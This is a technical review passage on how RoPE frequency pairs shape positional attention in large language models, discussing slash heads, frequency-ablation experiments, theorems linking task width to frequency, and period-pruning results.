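In every layer, the slow pairs had the longest vectors on average. The fast pairs were strong mainly in the first and last layers. Value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern, so the preference for slow pairs probably comes from the rotation. Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic gave very similar profiles.

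Llama 3.1 8B also favours slow pairs. Its base is 500,000 instead of Gemma's 10,000, so more of its pairs are slow. But the strong pairs begin at similar speeds in both models, about 0.0006 radians per token in Gemma and about 0.0003 in Llama. The Llama figure comes from the formula in the appendix, $500{,}000^{-40/64}$, which the paper rounds to 0.0001.

Some heads differ greatly from the average. Two heads in Gemma's first layer had unusually long key vectors in the fastest-rotating pairs. One attends to each token's own position, and the other attends to the previous token. Barbero and colleagues found that strong fast pairs consistently indicated a head that attends by position alone.

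They also checked whether these heads work like the one in their proof, where every wave peaks at the chosen offset. If so, the logit at that offset should equal the product of the query and key lengths, divided by $\sqrt d$. In the first-layer head that attends to its own position, the logits were typically 70–80% of this maximum. In the previous-token head, the logits were only 18–45% of the maximum, though still well above those for the token's own position. The previous-token head therefore resembles the one in the proof only loosely, and many of its waves must peak elsewhere or contribute little.

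For slow pairs, vector lengths can be as misleading as the energies discussed earlier. A slow wave that is the same for all tokens has almost no effect on attention over a short text, even when the vectors are long.

### What a single head can do with and without RoPE

Fast pairs let a head put nearly all its attention on its own position or on the previous one, which it could not do without position encoding. Barbero and colleagues prove this limit using a sequence with a start marker followed by the same token twice. Without position encoding, the two copies have identical keys, so they get identical attention weights. The start marker also gets some attention, so each copy's weight is below 1/2.

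This applies to a head that works alone. In later layers, earlier heads may already have used the causal mask to make the two copies different, as they do in GPT-2 Small. Gemma's previous-token head is in the first layer, so no earlier head can have done this.

RoPE also lets a head favour larger offsets. For any nonzero query and any offset $r$, there is a key that gives the highest logit at $r$. That key is a copy of the query with each pair rotated by $\omega_f r$, which makes all the waves peak together at $r$.

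RoPE does not necessarily make attention decrease with distance, although this is a common justification for using it. The logits tend to decrease with distance if every query and key is the same constant vector, because each frequency's wave then peaks at offset 0. But training can change the phases, which can move the peak or leave the waves without a common peak.

### Slash heads in three large models

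*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* looked for positional heads more systematically, in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each head and offset, it computed a slash score, which is the average attention weight at that offset, over 500 long prompts cut to 6,000 tokens each. It left out the first four positions. A head counted as a slash head at a short offset if its score there was at least 0.1.

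All three models had such heads at offsets from 0 to 4. Most of them attended to the current position or the previous one. In each model, some were close to the output, not just in the first layers.

To find out whether the pattern depends on the text, the study replaced the prompts with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Most heads kept at least half their slash score, and many scored higher than before:

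| Model | Offset | Score on real prompts | Score on random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-7B | 1 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Llama3-8B | 1 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama3-8B | 4 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The increases likely occur because real text has more tokens that draw attention away from the preferred offset than random text does.

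The study concludes that slash patterns are intrinsic to the architecture. Its results on random prompts support a narrower claim, that the patterns are stored in the trained weights and don't need meaningful text. Comparing random prompts with meaningful ones can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of training, because the same trained weights process both.

The test is even weaker for offset 0, because a head could attend to the current token by matching identical tokens, without using position. In a random prompt of 6,000 tokens from Qwen's vocabulary of about 150,000, most tokens have no earlier copy, so such a head would also get a high score. The results for offset 1 and above don't have this problem.

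### Why the waves barely depend on the tokens

The slash-head study measured how constant a head's queries are by stacking the query vectors of all tokens into a matrix and calculating the fraction of their total squared length that lies along a single direction. A value of 1 means that the matrix has rank one, so all the queries point along the same line. The study measured keys the same way, and took both queries and keys before RoPE rotates them.

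In each model, the average value across the slash heads was above 0.9 for either the queries or the keys. The vectors entering these heads varied far more. In the heads listed in the appendix, a single direction accounted for only 17–46% of the input vectors' squared length, and reaching 95% took at least 155 dimensions. The query and key matrices also have high rank, so the similarity among the queries or keys comes from how these matrices combine with their input.

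In the first layers of Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings form a cone, all at roughly the same angle to one axis. A head that mostly reads the component along that axis gets nearly the same query or key from every token. Qwen2.5 instead adds a trained constant vector to each query and key, and the study attributes the similarity across tokens to the large size of these vectors. In both cases, the head has something close to the constant coordinate that Wendler assumed in his hand-built previous-token head.

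When a head's queries and keys are nearly constant, the head has a positional kernel that is a sum of waves, and it attends most strongly at the relative positions where that sum is largest.

The queries and keys are only nearly constant, though, and often not equally so. In one Qwen head with a slash score of 1.00 at offset 0, a single direction accounts for 99% of the squared length of the queries but only 70% for the keys. The remaining 30% lets the waves vary noticeably with the key token. One Gemma head also scored 1.00 at offset 0, with only 78% for the queries and 73% for the keys. So a rank-one structure makes a slash pattern easy to produce, but a head can attend very sharply without it, at least to its own position.

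### Leaving some pairs unrotated

The study divided the frequency pairs into fast, medium and slow thirds to find out which frequencies produce the slash pattern. It then left six pairs in one third unrotated and recalculated the attention weights. These pairs still contributed information about content, but no longer about distance.

Averaging the scores for the heads and offsets listed in the study's appendix gives the following:

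| Model | All pairs rotated | Six fast pairs unrotated | Six medium pairs unrotated | Six slow pairs unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Leaving fast pairs unrotated has by far the largest effect. The loss is greatest at offset 1:

| Model | Offset | All pairs rotated | Fast | Medium | Slow |
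|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-7B | 1 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-7B | 1 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Llama3-8B | 0 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Llama3-8B | 1 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Heads that attend to their own position are less sensitive to leaving a pair unrotated than previous-token heads are. This makes sense because RoPE doesn't rotate the query relative to the key at offset 0, so leaving a pair unrotated doesn't change the logit there and only raises some of the competing logits. In a previous-token head, it also lowers the logit at offset 1.

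In the third row of this table, the score falls from 0.36 to 0.28 whichever third of the frequencies the test changes. The scores of several other Gemma heads also fall equally in all three tests. The fast, medium and slow pairs are unlikely to matter equally, so the drop more likely comes from something the tests share, such as a difference in how the study computed the original and modified scores. The medium and slow pairs in Gemma may therefore matter even less than the averages suggest.

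As expected, slow pairs have little effect at such short offsets. With Llama's base of 500,000 and 64 pairs, the fast third has periods of about 6 to 380 tokens, the medium third about 470 to 28,000, and the slow third 35,000 or more. Over five tokens, even the fastest pair in the slow third turns by less than 0.001 radians, so stopping its rotation hardly changes the logits. The test is more informative about the fast pairs, because it shows that these heads cannot find the previous token without them.

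### A theorem for a shallow transformer

The slash-head study also proves that training can produce a previous-token head in a small, idealized transformer. The model has two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward layers. It learns a regression task from examples in the prompt:

$$x_1,\ y_1,\ x_2,\ y_2,\ \dots,\ x_q \qquad\text{with } y_i = w\cdot x_i$$

Each input $x_i$ is one of $K$ perpendicular unit vectors, all equally likely. The vector $w$ is different for each prompt, and the model has to predict the label of the last input, $x_q$. It can do this by finding an earlier example with the same input and copying its label. But the token for $y_i$ contains no information about $x_i$, so the first layer has to copy that information from the previous position.

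The theorem makes three main assumptions:

1. Every token vector contains the same constant vector, in coordinates separate from its content. This is the cone in a simplified form.
2. The pairs that hold content rotate so slowly that they hardly move over the length of the prompt.
3. The waves of the pairs that hold the constant vector add up to a spike.

With $N$ positions and frequencies $\theta_s$ for the constant part, the third assumption is

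$$\Big|\sum_s \cos(\theta_s x) - C_1\,\delta(x) - C_2\Big| \le \frac{L\,C_1}{N} \qquad\text{for every whole number } |x|\le N$$

where $\delta(x)$ is 1 at $x=0$ and 0 elsewhere, and $C_1$, $C_2$ and $L$ are constants. So the sum must be high at zero and almost flat everywhere else.

Only the query matrices are trainable. The first layer's key is $(1,0,1,0,\dots)$ at every position, as in Wendler's construction. Gradient descent trains the first layer's queries, starting from zero, then the second layer's.

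Under these conditions, the first layer learns to put a weight of at least $1-\epsilon_1$ on the previous token, where $\epsilon_1$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. The second layer then learns to attend to examples whose input matches $x_q$, and the prediction error becomes small. The same reasoning would give a slash head at offset $\Delta$ if each label came $\Delta$ positions after its input. The task therefore determines the offset, while RoPE and the constant vector let the head attend there, so the architecture alone probably doesn't explain slash heads.

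The spike assumption is very demanding. If the constant part has $d_c$ coordinates, its $d_c/2$ waves give a logit matrix of rank at most $d_c$, by the same argument that limited the number of frequencies in a head. A matrix with a spike on its diagonal and a constant elsewhere generally has rank $N$. The best rank-$d_c$ approximation to it has a typical error per entry of at least $C_1\sqrt{N-d_c-1}/N$, so the assumption can hold only if

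$$L \ge \sqrt{N-d_c-1}$$

For 1,000 positions and 64 coordinates, $L$ must be at least 31, and it must grow with the prompt. But the theorem assumes that $L$ is constant and that $N$ is much larger than the model's dimension. This assumption can't hold for long prompts, though some version of the result may hold under a weaker one.

The frequencies in real models are also far from this ideal. With equal amplitudes, the 21 waves in Llama's fast third add up to 21 at offset 0, 19.6 at offset 1 and 16.1 at offset 2, so the peak is rounded, as in Wendler's construction. In its own, looser check, the study plotted the sums of the strongest frequencies in the three large models and found a similar peak at offset 0.

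The theorem also doesn't explain why a few frequencies dominate. In the spike condition, it gives every wave in the constant part the same amplitude, which is the flattest spectrum possible. The amplitudes may differ after training, but the theorem doesn't predict which will be largest.

### Rebuilding logits from average queries and keys

If queries and keys barely vary, their averages should be enough to predict the logits. To test this, *TriAttention* averaged each head's queries and keys before rotation and put the averages into the RoPE formula, which gives one predicted curve of logit against offset per head. It then correlated this curve with each query's actual logits at offsets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, using a text of about 10,000 tokens, and averaged the correlations over queries.

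*TriAttention* used the first head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B as its illustration, to avoid picking a favourable example. The average correlation for that head was 0.72. Across all heads in three large models, from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama3 families, the mean correlation was above 0.5, and the most common values were between about 0.6 and 0.9. Some heads are therefore much less predictable than the illustrated one.

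A correlation of 0.72 means that the curve explains about half the variance in a query's logits at the tested offsets. These offsets double each time, so each query on this text has at most 14 of them, ten of which fall within the last 512 tokens. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale. If the predicted waves had half the right amplitude, the correlation would be just as high, but the softmax would produce much more spread-out attention weights.

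These correlations are modest given how concentrated the vectors are. The concentration ratio described earlier, which equals 1 when all the vectors point the same way, averages 0.977 to 0.980 in Qwen3-8B. It is almost the same for mathematics, code and chat.

One explanation is that the ratio depends mostly on the pairs with the longest vectors. If these are slow pairs, as in Gemma, a head can have very similar keys while its average wave hardly changes with distance. Much of the variation in the logits may then come from the small differences between keys. At a ratio of 0.95, about 10% of the squared length lies in deviations from the average if all the vectors are equally long. These deviations can easily matter more than a slow wave that changes by 1% over the text.

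*TriAttention* uses the predicted curves to decide which old keys a model can delete from memory during long calculations. Each stored key gets a wave-based score, computed from the average query and the key's own vector, plus a second score based on vector lengths. With room for 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 42.1% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. It solved 18.8% without the wave-based score and 57.1% when it kept every key. The wave-based score also uses each key's content, so the improvement doesn't come from distance alone.

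### What do the slow pairs carry?

Slow pairs hardly rotate over moderate distances, so a head can use them to compare content almost regardless of position. A head could also use the small rotation to tell nearby tokens from distant ones, without locating them precisely. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* contains both ideas. It introduces low frequencies as a way to capture long-range dependencies, but in its theorem the slow pairs store content.

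Barbero and colleagues conjecture that the slow pairs carry content. Their most detailed example is the apostrophe head described earlier, which attends to the start marker by default. One of its slow pairs turns by about 0.0002 radians per token. In that pair, an ordinary token's query is about $(-4.1, 11.3)$, an ordinary key is $(11.2, -3.5)$, and the start marker's key is $(-2.5, 1.3)$. The query's dot product is therefore about −85.5 with an ordinary key and 24.9 with the start marker's key.

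After division by $\sqrt{256} = 16$, the pair adds −5.3 to the logit of an ordinary token and 1.6 to that of the start marker. These values leave out the rotation, which gradually changes both. Applying the RoPE formula to the same vectors gives:

| Offset | Ordinary key | Start marker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.3 | 1.6 |
| 4,000 | −8.8 | 2.1 |
| 8,000 | −6.6 | 1.3 |
| 12,000 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The pair favours the start marker throughout Gemma's context of about 8,000 tokens, so it reliably distinguishes two kinds of token. The preference would disappear at around 12,000 tokens. Barbero and colleagues prove more generally that, in a long enough sequence, a head with one frequency can't reliably attend to a particular token at every position. The proof doesn't cover heads with several frequencies, which may be able to compensate.

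The same pair also carries some information about distance. An ordinary token 4,000 positions back has a logit 3.5 lower than one nearby, which is a large difference after the softmax. This probably matters little in this head, because the start marker already gets most of the attention. But a strong slow pair can separate tokens by both content and rough distance.

This also makes such a pair hard to classify from averages. The pair seems to matter mainly because one rare token has a different key. But ordinary tokens all have nearly the same query and nearly the same key in it, so the ratio $K_m/E_m$ from earlier would be close to 1, as it would for a purely positional wave.

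To test whether models need the slow rotations at all, Barbero and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch with some pairs left unrotated. They used texts of 8,192 tokens and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better:

| Rotated pairs | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All except the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
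| All except the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Only the fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |

The waves in the slowest quarter have periods of about 6,300 tokens or more. Removing their rotation did no harm, which suggests that the model doesn't need them to measure distance at this text length, though it can still use them for content. Rotating only the fastest quarter, with periods of up to about 60 tokens, gave 83% of RoPE's improvement on Wikipedia and 66% on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and dialogues. Some of the rest must come from waves of intermediate speed.

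The differences are small, however, and the study reports just one value for each design, so some of them could be chance. The slash heads in the trained models above need the fast pairs, but a model trained without them seems to do almost as well as standard RoPE. Its perplexity is slightly lower on Wikipedia and only 0.4% higher on FlanV2. It may find the previous token with slower waves and larger amplitudes, or with the help of the causal mask.

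The slash-head study tested heads that look far back, where slow pairs should matter most if they mainly measure long distances. Leaving fast pairs unrotated reduced these heads' scores, while the slow pairs again had the least effect. The test used Llama3 and Qwen2.5, with offsets from 500 to 5,000 and a much lower threshold of 0.001, about five times the weight under uniform attention. Such heads appeared only in the first two layers or so.

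These heads may not be tuned to a particular distance, though. One head in Llama's first layer passes the threshold at 46 offsets between 563 and 3,574, often several in a row, as one would expect if fast waves happened to line up again far from their main peak. The test also measures attention at exact offsets, which slow waves can't single out, so it would miss a head that attends more to the distant half of a text.

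The evidence suggests that these large models use the slowest pairs mainly for content, at least in texts of up to about 8,000 tokens. It is weaker for pairs whose periods are similar to the length of the text. Those pairs rotate enough to distinguish nearby tokens from distant ones, and a model trained on a task that depends on distant tokens could learn to use them for that.

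## Does the span of the task decide which frequencies a head uses?

Researchers can't control which distances matter in natural text, so language models trained on it aren't enough to test whether a task's span determines which frequencies a head uses. Two groups therefore trained very small transformers on artificial data. Each varied one width in the data and measured which frequency pairs the trained head used. In both experiments, the head used lower frequencies as the width grew.

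### Blocks of similar tokens

Wu and colleagues generated sequences of 4,096 numbers, divided into blocks of $B$ numbers. Each block has a hidden value of +1 or −1, and each number is its block's value plus independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. At each position, the network has to output the number from 16 positions earlier. This target stays the same as $B$ doubles repeatedly from 32 to 2,048.

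The network has two layers with one head each, RoPE with a base of 10,000, and no feed-forward layers. Wu and colleagues trained it for 200 steps on batches of 32 sequences. They then measured each pair's energy $E_m$, the average squared amplitude of its wave, in the second layer, and condensed the energies into one effective frequency:

$$\omega_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(\sum_m p_m \log \omega_m\Big), \qquad p_m = \frac{E_m}{\sum_n E_n}$$

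The energy-weighted geometric mean of the RoPE frequencies fell as the blocks got longer. It roughly followed the curve $3.02/B$, where $B$ is the block length, which runs from 0.094 radians per token for the shortest blocks to 0.0015 for the longest. Only the block length differed between the runs, so this systematic shift almost certainly comes from the data.

But the effective frequency is an average, so it can't show whether the spectrum is Fourier-sparse. If all pairs had equal energy, it would be about 0.01. The fitted curve is close to that value at $B = 256$, where a head with one strong band could have the same effective frequency as a head with a flat spectrum. The shortest and longest blocks are more informative because their effective frequencies are well above or below 0.01.

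The constant 3.02 is also less certain than it looks. If the fit minimizes squared errors in the frequencies, the run with $B = 32$ gets 75% of the weight, because its frequency is by far the largest. A fit to the logarithms of the frequencies would weight all seven runs equally.

A more serious problem is that the task requires only the token 16 positions back. A head that copies this token makes no error at any block length, so the dependency width is 16 in every run. Wu and colleagues instead read the width from the autocorrelation of the data, which reaches zero at offset $B$. But for a lookup task in an appendix, where each value comes $g$ tokens after its key, they place the dependency at the single offset $g$. The same reasoning would give the block task a frequency of $\pi/16 \approx 0.2$ for every $B$.

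The measured frequencies are far from this, so the networks probably weren't copying the target. They may have averaged many tokens in the same block. When blocks are long, a good estimate of the hidden value cuts the expected squared error from 2 to about 1, and the head doesn't have to find a particular position. Longer blocks let the head average over more offsets, which would explain the slower waves. Two hundred steps may be too few to learn anything more exact. Reporting each network's error alongside its spectrum would settle whether it was copying or averaging.

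### Finding a token in a window

In the second experiment, from *AdaRoPE*, the answer itself depends on the width. Each sequence contains background tokens, one marked token, and a query token at the end. A model with one layer and one head has to answer whether the marked token lies in a window of width $W$ around a fixed position $c$.

With 8 coordinates, $c = 512$ and $W = 32$, the trained head relied mainly on the second of its four frequency pairs. If the base is the usual 10,000, the pairs turn by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. A wave is positive for half of each cycle, which at 0.1 radians per token is about 31 tokens, almost the width of the window. The close match is partly luck, since the neighbouring pairs are ten times faster and ten times slower. The trend across window widths is better evidence, because the fast pairs contributed less and the active band moved to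 slower ones as $W$ grew from 1 to 32, 128 and 512.

A wave at 0.1 radians per token peaks again every 63 tokens, so on its own it would also accept marked tokens well outside the window. The other pairs could rule these out, but their frequencies are poorly placed for it. When *AdaRoPE* made the frequencies trainable, the head used all four pairs, and its accuracy was clearly higher. (*AdaRoPE* shows the gap as a curve over $W$.)

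This comparison suggests one reason why a few frequencies dominate in RoPE heads. A fixed geometric grid may have only one or two pairs in the range a task needs, so the rest go unused. If training can move the unused pairs into that range, the head uses its pairs more evenly. *AdaRoPE* found the same effect in language models. Sparsity across RoPE pairs therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the task needs only a few frequencies.

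Learned frequencies helped language models only slightly. In a model with 430 million parameters, they raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 50.65% to 50.77% and lowered the training loss from 2.692 to 2.683. The full method, which also learns how to scale each head's logits with text length, reached 51.23%. When all heads shared one set of learned frequencies, the score was 50.90%. These differences are too small for a single training run of each version to establish firmly.

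The window experiment also suggests a different meaning of "width" from the one in the block experiment. Since the phase can put the peak at any distance, the frequency only has to suit the spread of the relevant offsets, which is 32 here however far away the window is. In a 1,024-token sequence, for example, the far edge of the window is 528 positions from the query. A half-cycle of that length has a frequency of 0.006, which is closest to the third pair, but the head mainly used the second.

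### The best single frequency

Wu and colleagues support their experiment with a theorem. Let the relevant offsets $r$ follow some probability distribution between 0 and $W$, with at least some of them above 0. The utility of a frequency $\omega$ is

$$U(\omega) = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \cos \omega r\big]$$

The quantity $1 - \cos\omega r$ is the difference between the wave's values at offset 0 and offset $r$. It is 0 when the two values are equal and 2 when the offsets are half a cycle apart.

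The theorem considers only frequencies with $\omega W \le \pi$, so that the wave completes at most half a cycle over the width. Within half a cycle, a larger distance always means a larger contrast. Beyond it the contrast starts to fall again, and two different distances can have the same value. Among the allowed frequencies, the theorem finds that the best is

$$\omega^\ast = \frac{\pi}{W}$$

The proof differentiates the utility:

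$$U'(\omega) = \mathbb{E}\big[r \sin \omega r\big]$$

If $\omega$ is below $\pi/W$ and $r$ is between 0 and $W$, then $\omega r$ is between 0 and $\pi$, where the sine is positive. The utility therefore increases with $\omega$ up to the largest allowed frequency, $\pi/W$.

So the distribution of offsets affects the answer only through its largest value. The theorem returns the upper limit of the allowed range. That limit comes from the half-cycle condition, which Wu and colleagues assume rather than derive from training. The condition is reasonable for a head with one wave, but a head with several waves can avoid the ambiguity by combining them, as in the earlier example with periods of 4, 16 and 64.

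### Dropping the half-cycle condition

To see how much the condition matters, suppose the offsets are spread evenly between 0 and $W$. With $x = \omega W$, the utility becomes

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{W}\int_0^W \cos \omega r \, dr = 1 - \frac{\sin x}{x}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\tan x = x$. The first positive solution, $x \approx 4.49$, is the global maximum. The unconstrained best frequency is therefore $4.49/W$, about 43% higher than $\pi/W$, and its utility is 1.22, compared with 1.00 at $\pi/W$.

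The data in the block experiment has a different profile. Two tokens at distance $r$ are in the same block with probability $1 - r/B$ on average, so relevance declines in a straight line from offset 0 to offset $B$. The utility is then

$$U = 1 - \frac{2(1-\cos x)}{x^2}, \qquad x = \omega B$$

It reaches its maximum of 1 at $x = 2\pi$ and again at every further multiple of $2\pi$. The three cases below show how much the answer depends on the profile:

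| Where the relevant offsets lie | Utility at $\pi/W$ | Best frequency without the condition | Utility there |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at $W$ | 2.00 | $\pi/W$, tied with odd multiples | 2.00 |
| Evenly from 0 to $W$ | 1.00 | $4.49/W$ | 1.22 |
| Declining in a straight line to $W$ | 0.59 | $2\pi/W$, tied with its multiples | 1.00 |

In each case the slowest of the best frequencies is still proportional to $1/W$, because $\omega$ and $W$ enter the utility only through their product if the profile keeps its shape when the width changes. Any other criterion based on $\omega r$ would give the same scaling. The measured decline in proportion to $1/B$ therefore supports a match between wavelength and width, but it doesn't distinguish Wu's utility from other criteria.

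Only the constant could distinguish between the two predictions, $\pi$ and the unconstrained $2\pi$. The measured value, 3.02, is closer to $\pi$, but it is an energy-weighted average over a whole spectrum, while the theorem concerns the best single wave. The constant also depends on how the width is defined. For profiles with long tails, Wu and colleagues suggest using the distance that contains a chosen share of the relevance. With a share of 90%, the width of the straight-line profile would be $0.68B$, and the predicted constant would rise to 4.6.

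The utility also compares every offset with offset 0, but a head may need to favour a group of offsets far from the query. In the window task, the head has to separate offsets inside the window from those outside it. A wave whose half-cycle is as long as the window separates them, so the same scale of $\pi/W$ appears for a different reason.

### What a window requires from a sum of waves

*AdaRoPE* proves a theorem for a head with many waves on the window task. It assumes a single attention layer, one query vector, and two kinds of key and value vectors, one for the marked token and one for the background. If the marked token is at position $t$, its logit is

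$$s_t = \sum_f A_f \cos(\omega_f t + \varphi_f)$$

The head must give the marked token a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$ if that token is within $W/2$ of the centre, and at most $\epsilon$ if it is more than $(1+g)W/2$ away. Any weight is allowed between these distances. All frequencies must lie between 0 and $\pi$, and $\epsilon$ must be small compared with the possible variation in the background logits.

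The theorem is about the average frequency, weighted by amplitude:

$$\bar\omega = \frac{\sum_f A_f\,\omega_f}{\sum_f A_f}$$

Any head that meets the requirements must satisfy

$$\frac{C_1}{gW/2 + 1} \;\le\; \bar\omega \;\le\; \frac{\pi}{W+1} + C_2$$

where $C_2$ drops out if no frequency exceeds $\pi/(W+1)$. The constants depend on the sequence length, $\epsilon$, and the query and key vectors.

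The lower bound comes from the edge of the window. Take 1,024 tokens, $\epsilon = 0.01$, and background logits of zero. The marked token's logit must then be at least 11.5 inside the window and at most 2.3 outside. With $W = 32$ and $g = 0.5$, the logit must fall by 9.2 within 8 positions, or 1.15 per position. So $\sum_f A_f\omega_f$ must be at least 1.15, because the slope of the sum can't exceed it. For a single wave, the slope condition alone requires an amplitude of 11.5 at 0.1 radians per token and 115 at 0.01.

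So the buffer sets the lower bound, and the width matters only because the buffer grows with it. A wide window with sharp edges would still need some fast waves or very large amplitudes. The trained model's task had sharp edges, since the correct answer changes from one position to the next. The model still moved to slower pairs, which suggests it may have lost accuracy near the edges.

The upper bound comes from averaging the logits over the window. A wave that completes several cycles inside the window has nearly as many negative values as positive ones, so it adds little to the average. In the proof, a wave contributes at most a fraction $\pi/((W+1)\omega)$ of its amplitude. Fast waves therefore do little to help a head that needs high logits throughout a wide window.

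However, the upper bound is weak for standard RoPE. RoPE's fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token, which exceeds $\pi/(W+1)$ whenever $W$ is 4 or more, and $C_2$ doesn't shrink as the window widens. In the example, $C_2 = \pi(1 - 11.5/\sum_f A_f)$, which is below 1 only if the required logit of 11.5 is more than 68% of the total amplitude. Otherwise the bound allows any average frequency up to 1, and no RoPE head can exceed that anyway. The experiment therefore shows more than the theorem proves, since the theorem doesn't rule out strong fast waves in a wide window for most heads.

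Both constants also depend on the trained vectors, so they change if a model learns longer queries and keys for a different $W$. The theorem limits what a given head can do, but it doesn't predict how the average frequency changes across separately trained models. It does rule out a head with no position encoding, for which $\bar\omega = 0$.

### Stretching the waves after training

If a head's waves fit one span, slowing them all down should make them fit a longer one. Wu and colleagues tested this with position interpolation, which divides every RoPE frequency by a factor $\alpha$. Each wave then has the value at offset $r$ that it had at $r/\alpha$, so the kernel stretches by a factor of $\alpha$.

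They trained a two-layer network on eight item-label pairs followed by a query item. The correct label always belonged to the fifth item, 8 tokens before the query, so the network could learn to attend either 8 tokens back or to the middle of the list. When tested on sixteen pairs, it still attended 8 tokens back. With $\alpha = 2$, its attention moved towards the middle, as expected if its preferred offset doubles from 8 tokens to 16. Because changing $\alpha$ changes the frequencies directly, this result is better evidence for a wave-based kernel than a spectrum alone.

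The stretch helps if the target moves to the middle of the longer list, and it hurts if the target stays 8 tokens back. Wu and colleagues also tried it on arithmetic problems with Llama-2-7B, a large language model with a context of 4,096 tokens. Stretching gave the model some accuracy on longer sequences but lowered its accuracy throughout. Adding problems makes the sequence longer, but the digits within each problem stay just as close together.

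### Language models before and after training

At random initialization, the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B has nearly equal energy in all its frequency pairs. After training, most of the energy is in a restricted range of low-frequency pairs. Wu and colleagues found that the spectrum averaged over heads was almost the same for written instructions and school mathematics problems. Llama-2-7B has a similar concentration after training.

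Given how energy is defined, it should start out evenly spread, because random query and key matrices have no preferred coordinates and $E_m$ doesn't depend on how fast a pair rotates. The comparison rules out a preference before training, but it doesn't show which property of the data or the optimizer creates the concentration. The span of the text may still matter even though the spectra are equal on two kinds of text, because the model learned its weights from a much broader mixture.

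Wu and colleagues varied the span in a task closer to language by training separate 12-layer models on artificial word problems that take 2, 5 or 10 operations to solve. Problems with more operations have longer text, and the information needed to solve them is spread over larger distances. The models for longer problems used lower effective frequencies across their layers. But the number of operations also changes how difficult the problems are and how many quantities the model must track, so the width of the span is not the only possible cause. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but doesn't test the $1/W$ rule.

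Width can't explain all the slow energy in large models either. For a context of 8,192 tokens, the half-cycle condition limits the theorem's optimal frequencies to at least $\pi/8{,}192 \approx 0.00038$. The strong pairs that Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma 7B begin at about 0.0006, and 18 of the model's 128 pairs are slower than 0.00038. A faster allowed wave would always have higher utility than these 18 pairs, so their energy fits better with the content role discussed earlier.

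### What a mixture of widths predicts

Language contains dependencies of many widths, from neighbouring words to topics that last for pages. Wu and colleagues suggest that each width favours its own frequency, so a mixture of widths should produce a band of frequencies. This is their explanation for the broad range of middle and low frequencies in language models.

Their theorem applies to any distribution of offsets, including a mixture, and always selects the single frequency set by the largest offset, so it doesn't imply a band of frequencies. Suppose 99% of the relevant tokens are one position back and 1% are 1,000 positions back. The theorem gives $\pi/1{,}000$, where the utility is only 0.02. RoPE's fastest pair, at 1 radian per token, has a utility of 0.46, but the half-cycle condition excludes it. A band follows only if one also assumes that different waves, or different heads, serve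 different widths.

This version is plausible and makes a clearer prediction. Heads that serve a narrow range of widths should have narrow spectra, and the average over all heads should be broad. It also implies that an average over heads, like the one for Qwen2.5-1.5B, is weak evidence of how sparse individual heads are.

*AdaRoPE* compares two very different heads in LLaMA-3-8B. It measures a head's effective length as $1/\sum_j a_{ij}^2$, the participation ratio of its attention weights. The head in the first layer has an effective length of a few hundred tokens, which grows with the context, and uses its frequency pairs fairly evenly. The head in layer 29 has an effective length of 1 to 2 tokens at every context length and uses only a few pairs strongly.

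These heads fit the idea that heads specialize, but they don't test the link between width and frequency. An effective length of 1 means almost all the attention goes to one token, which could be the previous token or the start marker thousands of positions away. The broad head isn't limited to slow waves, although a simple reading of the $1/W$ rule predicts that it would be. A better test would use each head's effect on the model's predictions to estimate the range of offsets the head needs, then compare that range with the head's spectrum.

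### Is one period enough?

Beyond the half-cycle, a wave starts to repeat values it has already taken, and after a full period it repeats completely. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WavePrune*, tested whether models need these repetitions. They kept each pair's contribution to the logit up to an offset of one period and set it to zero beyond that:

$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{f:\; r \le 2\pi/\omega_f} A_f\cos(\omega_f r + \varphi_f)$$

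The fastest pair therefore contributes only up to offset 6, while a pair with a period longer than the text is unaffected. Without any further training, this changed the scores on HELMET, a set of tests with long texts, as follows (averaged over contexts of about 64,000 and 128,000 tokens):

| Model | Original | One period per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral3-3B | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.7 | 40.0 |
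| Gemma3-12B | 38.2 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 38.2 | 35.2 |

The gain for Qwen3-8B is large, but the other three gains are only 0.5 to 1.2 points, small next to standard deviations of about 1.7 points on the long-document question task. Llama3.1-8B gets worse, which shows that at least one model relies on what the change removes. So most of these models can do without the later periods, but the evidence that the repetitions harm them comes mainly from Qwen3-8B.

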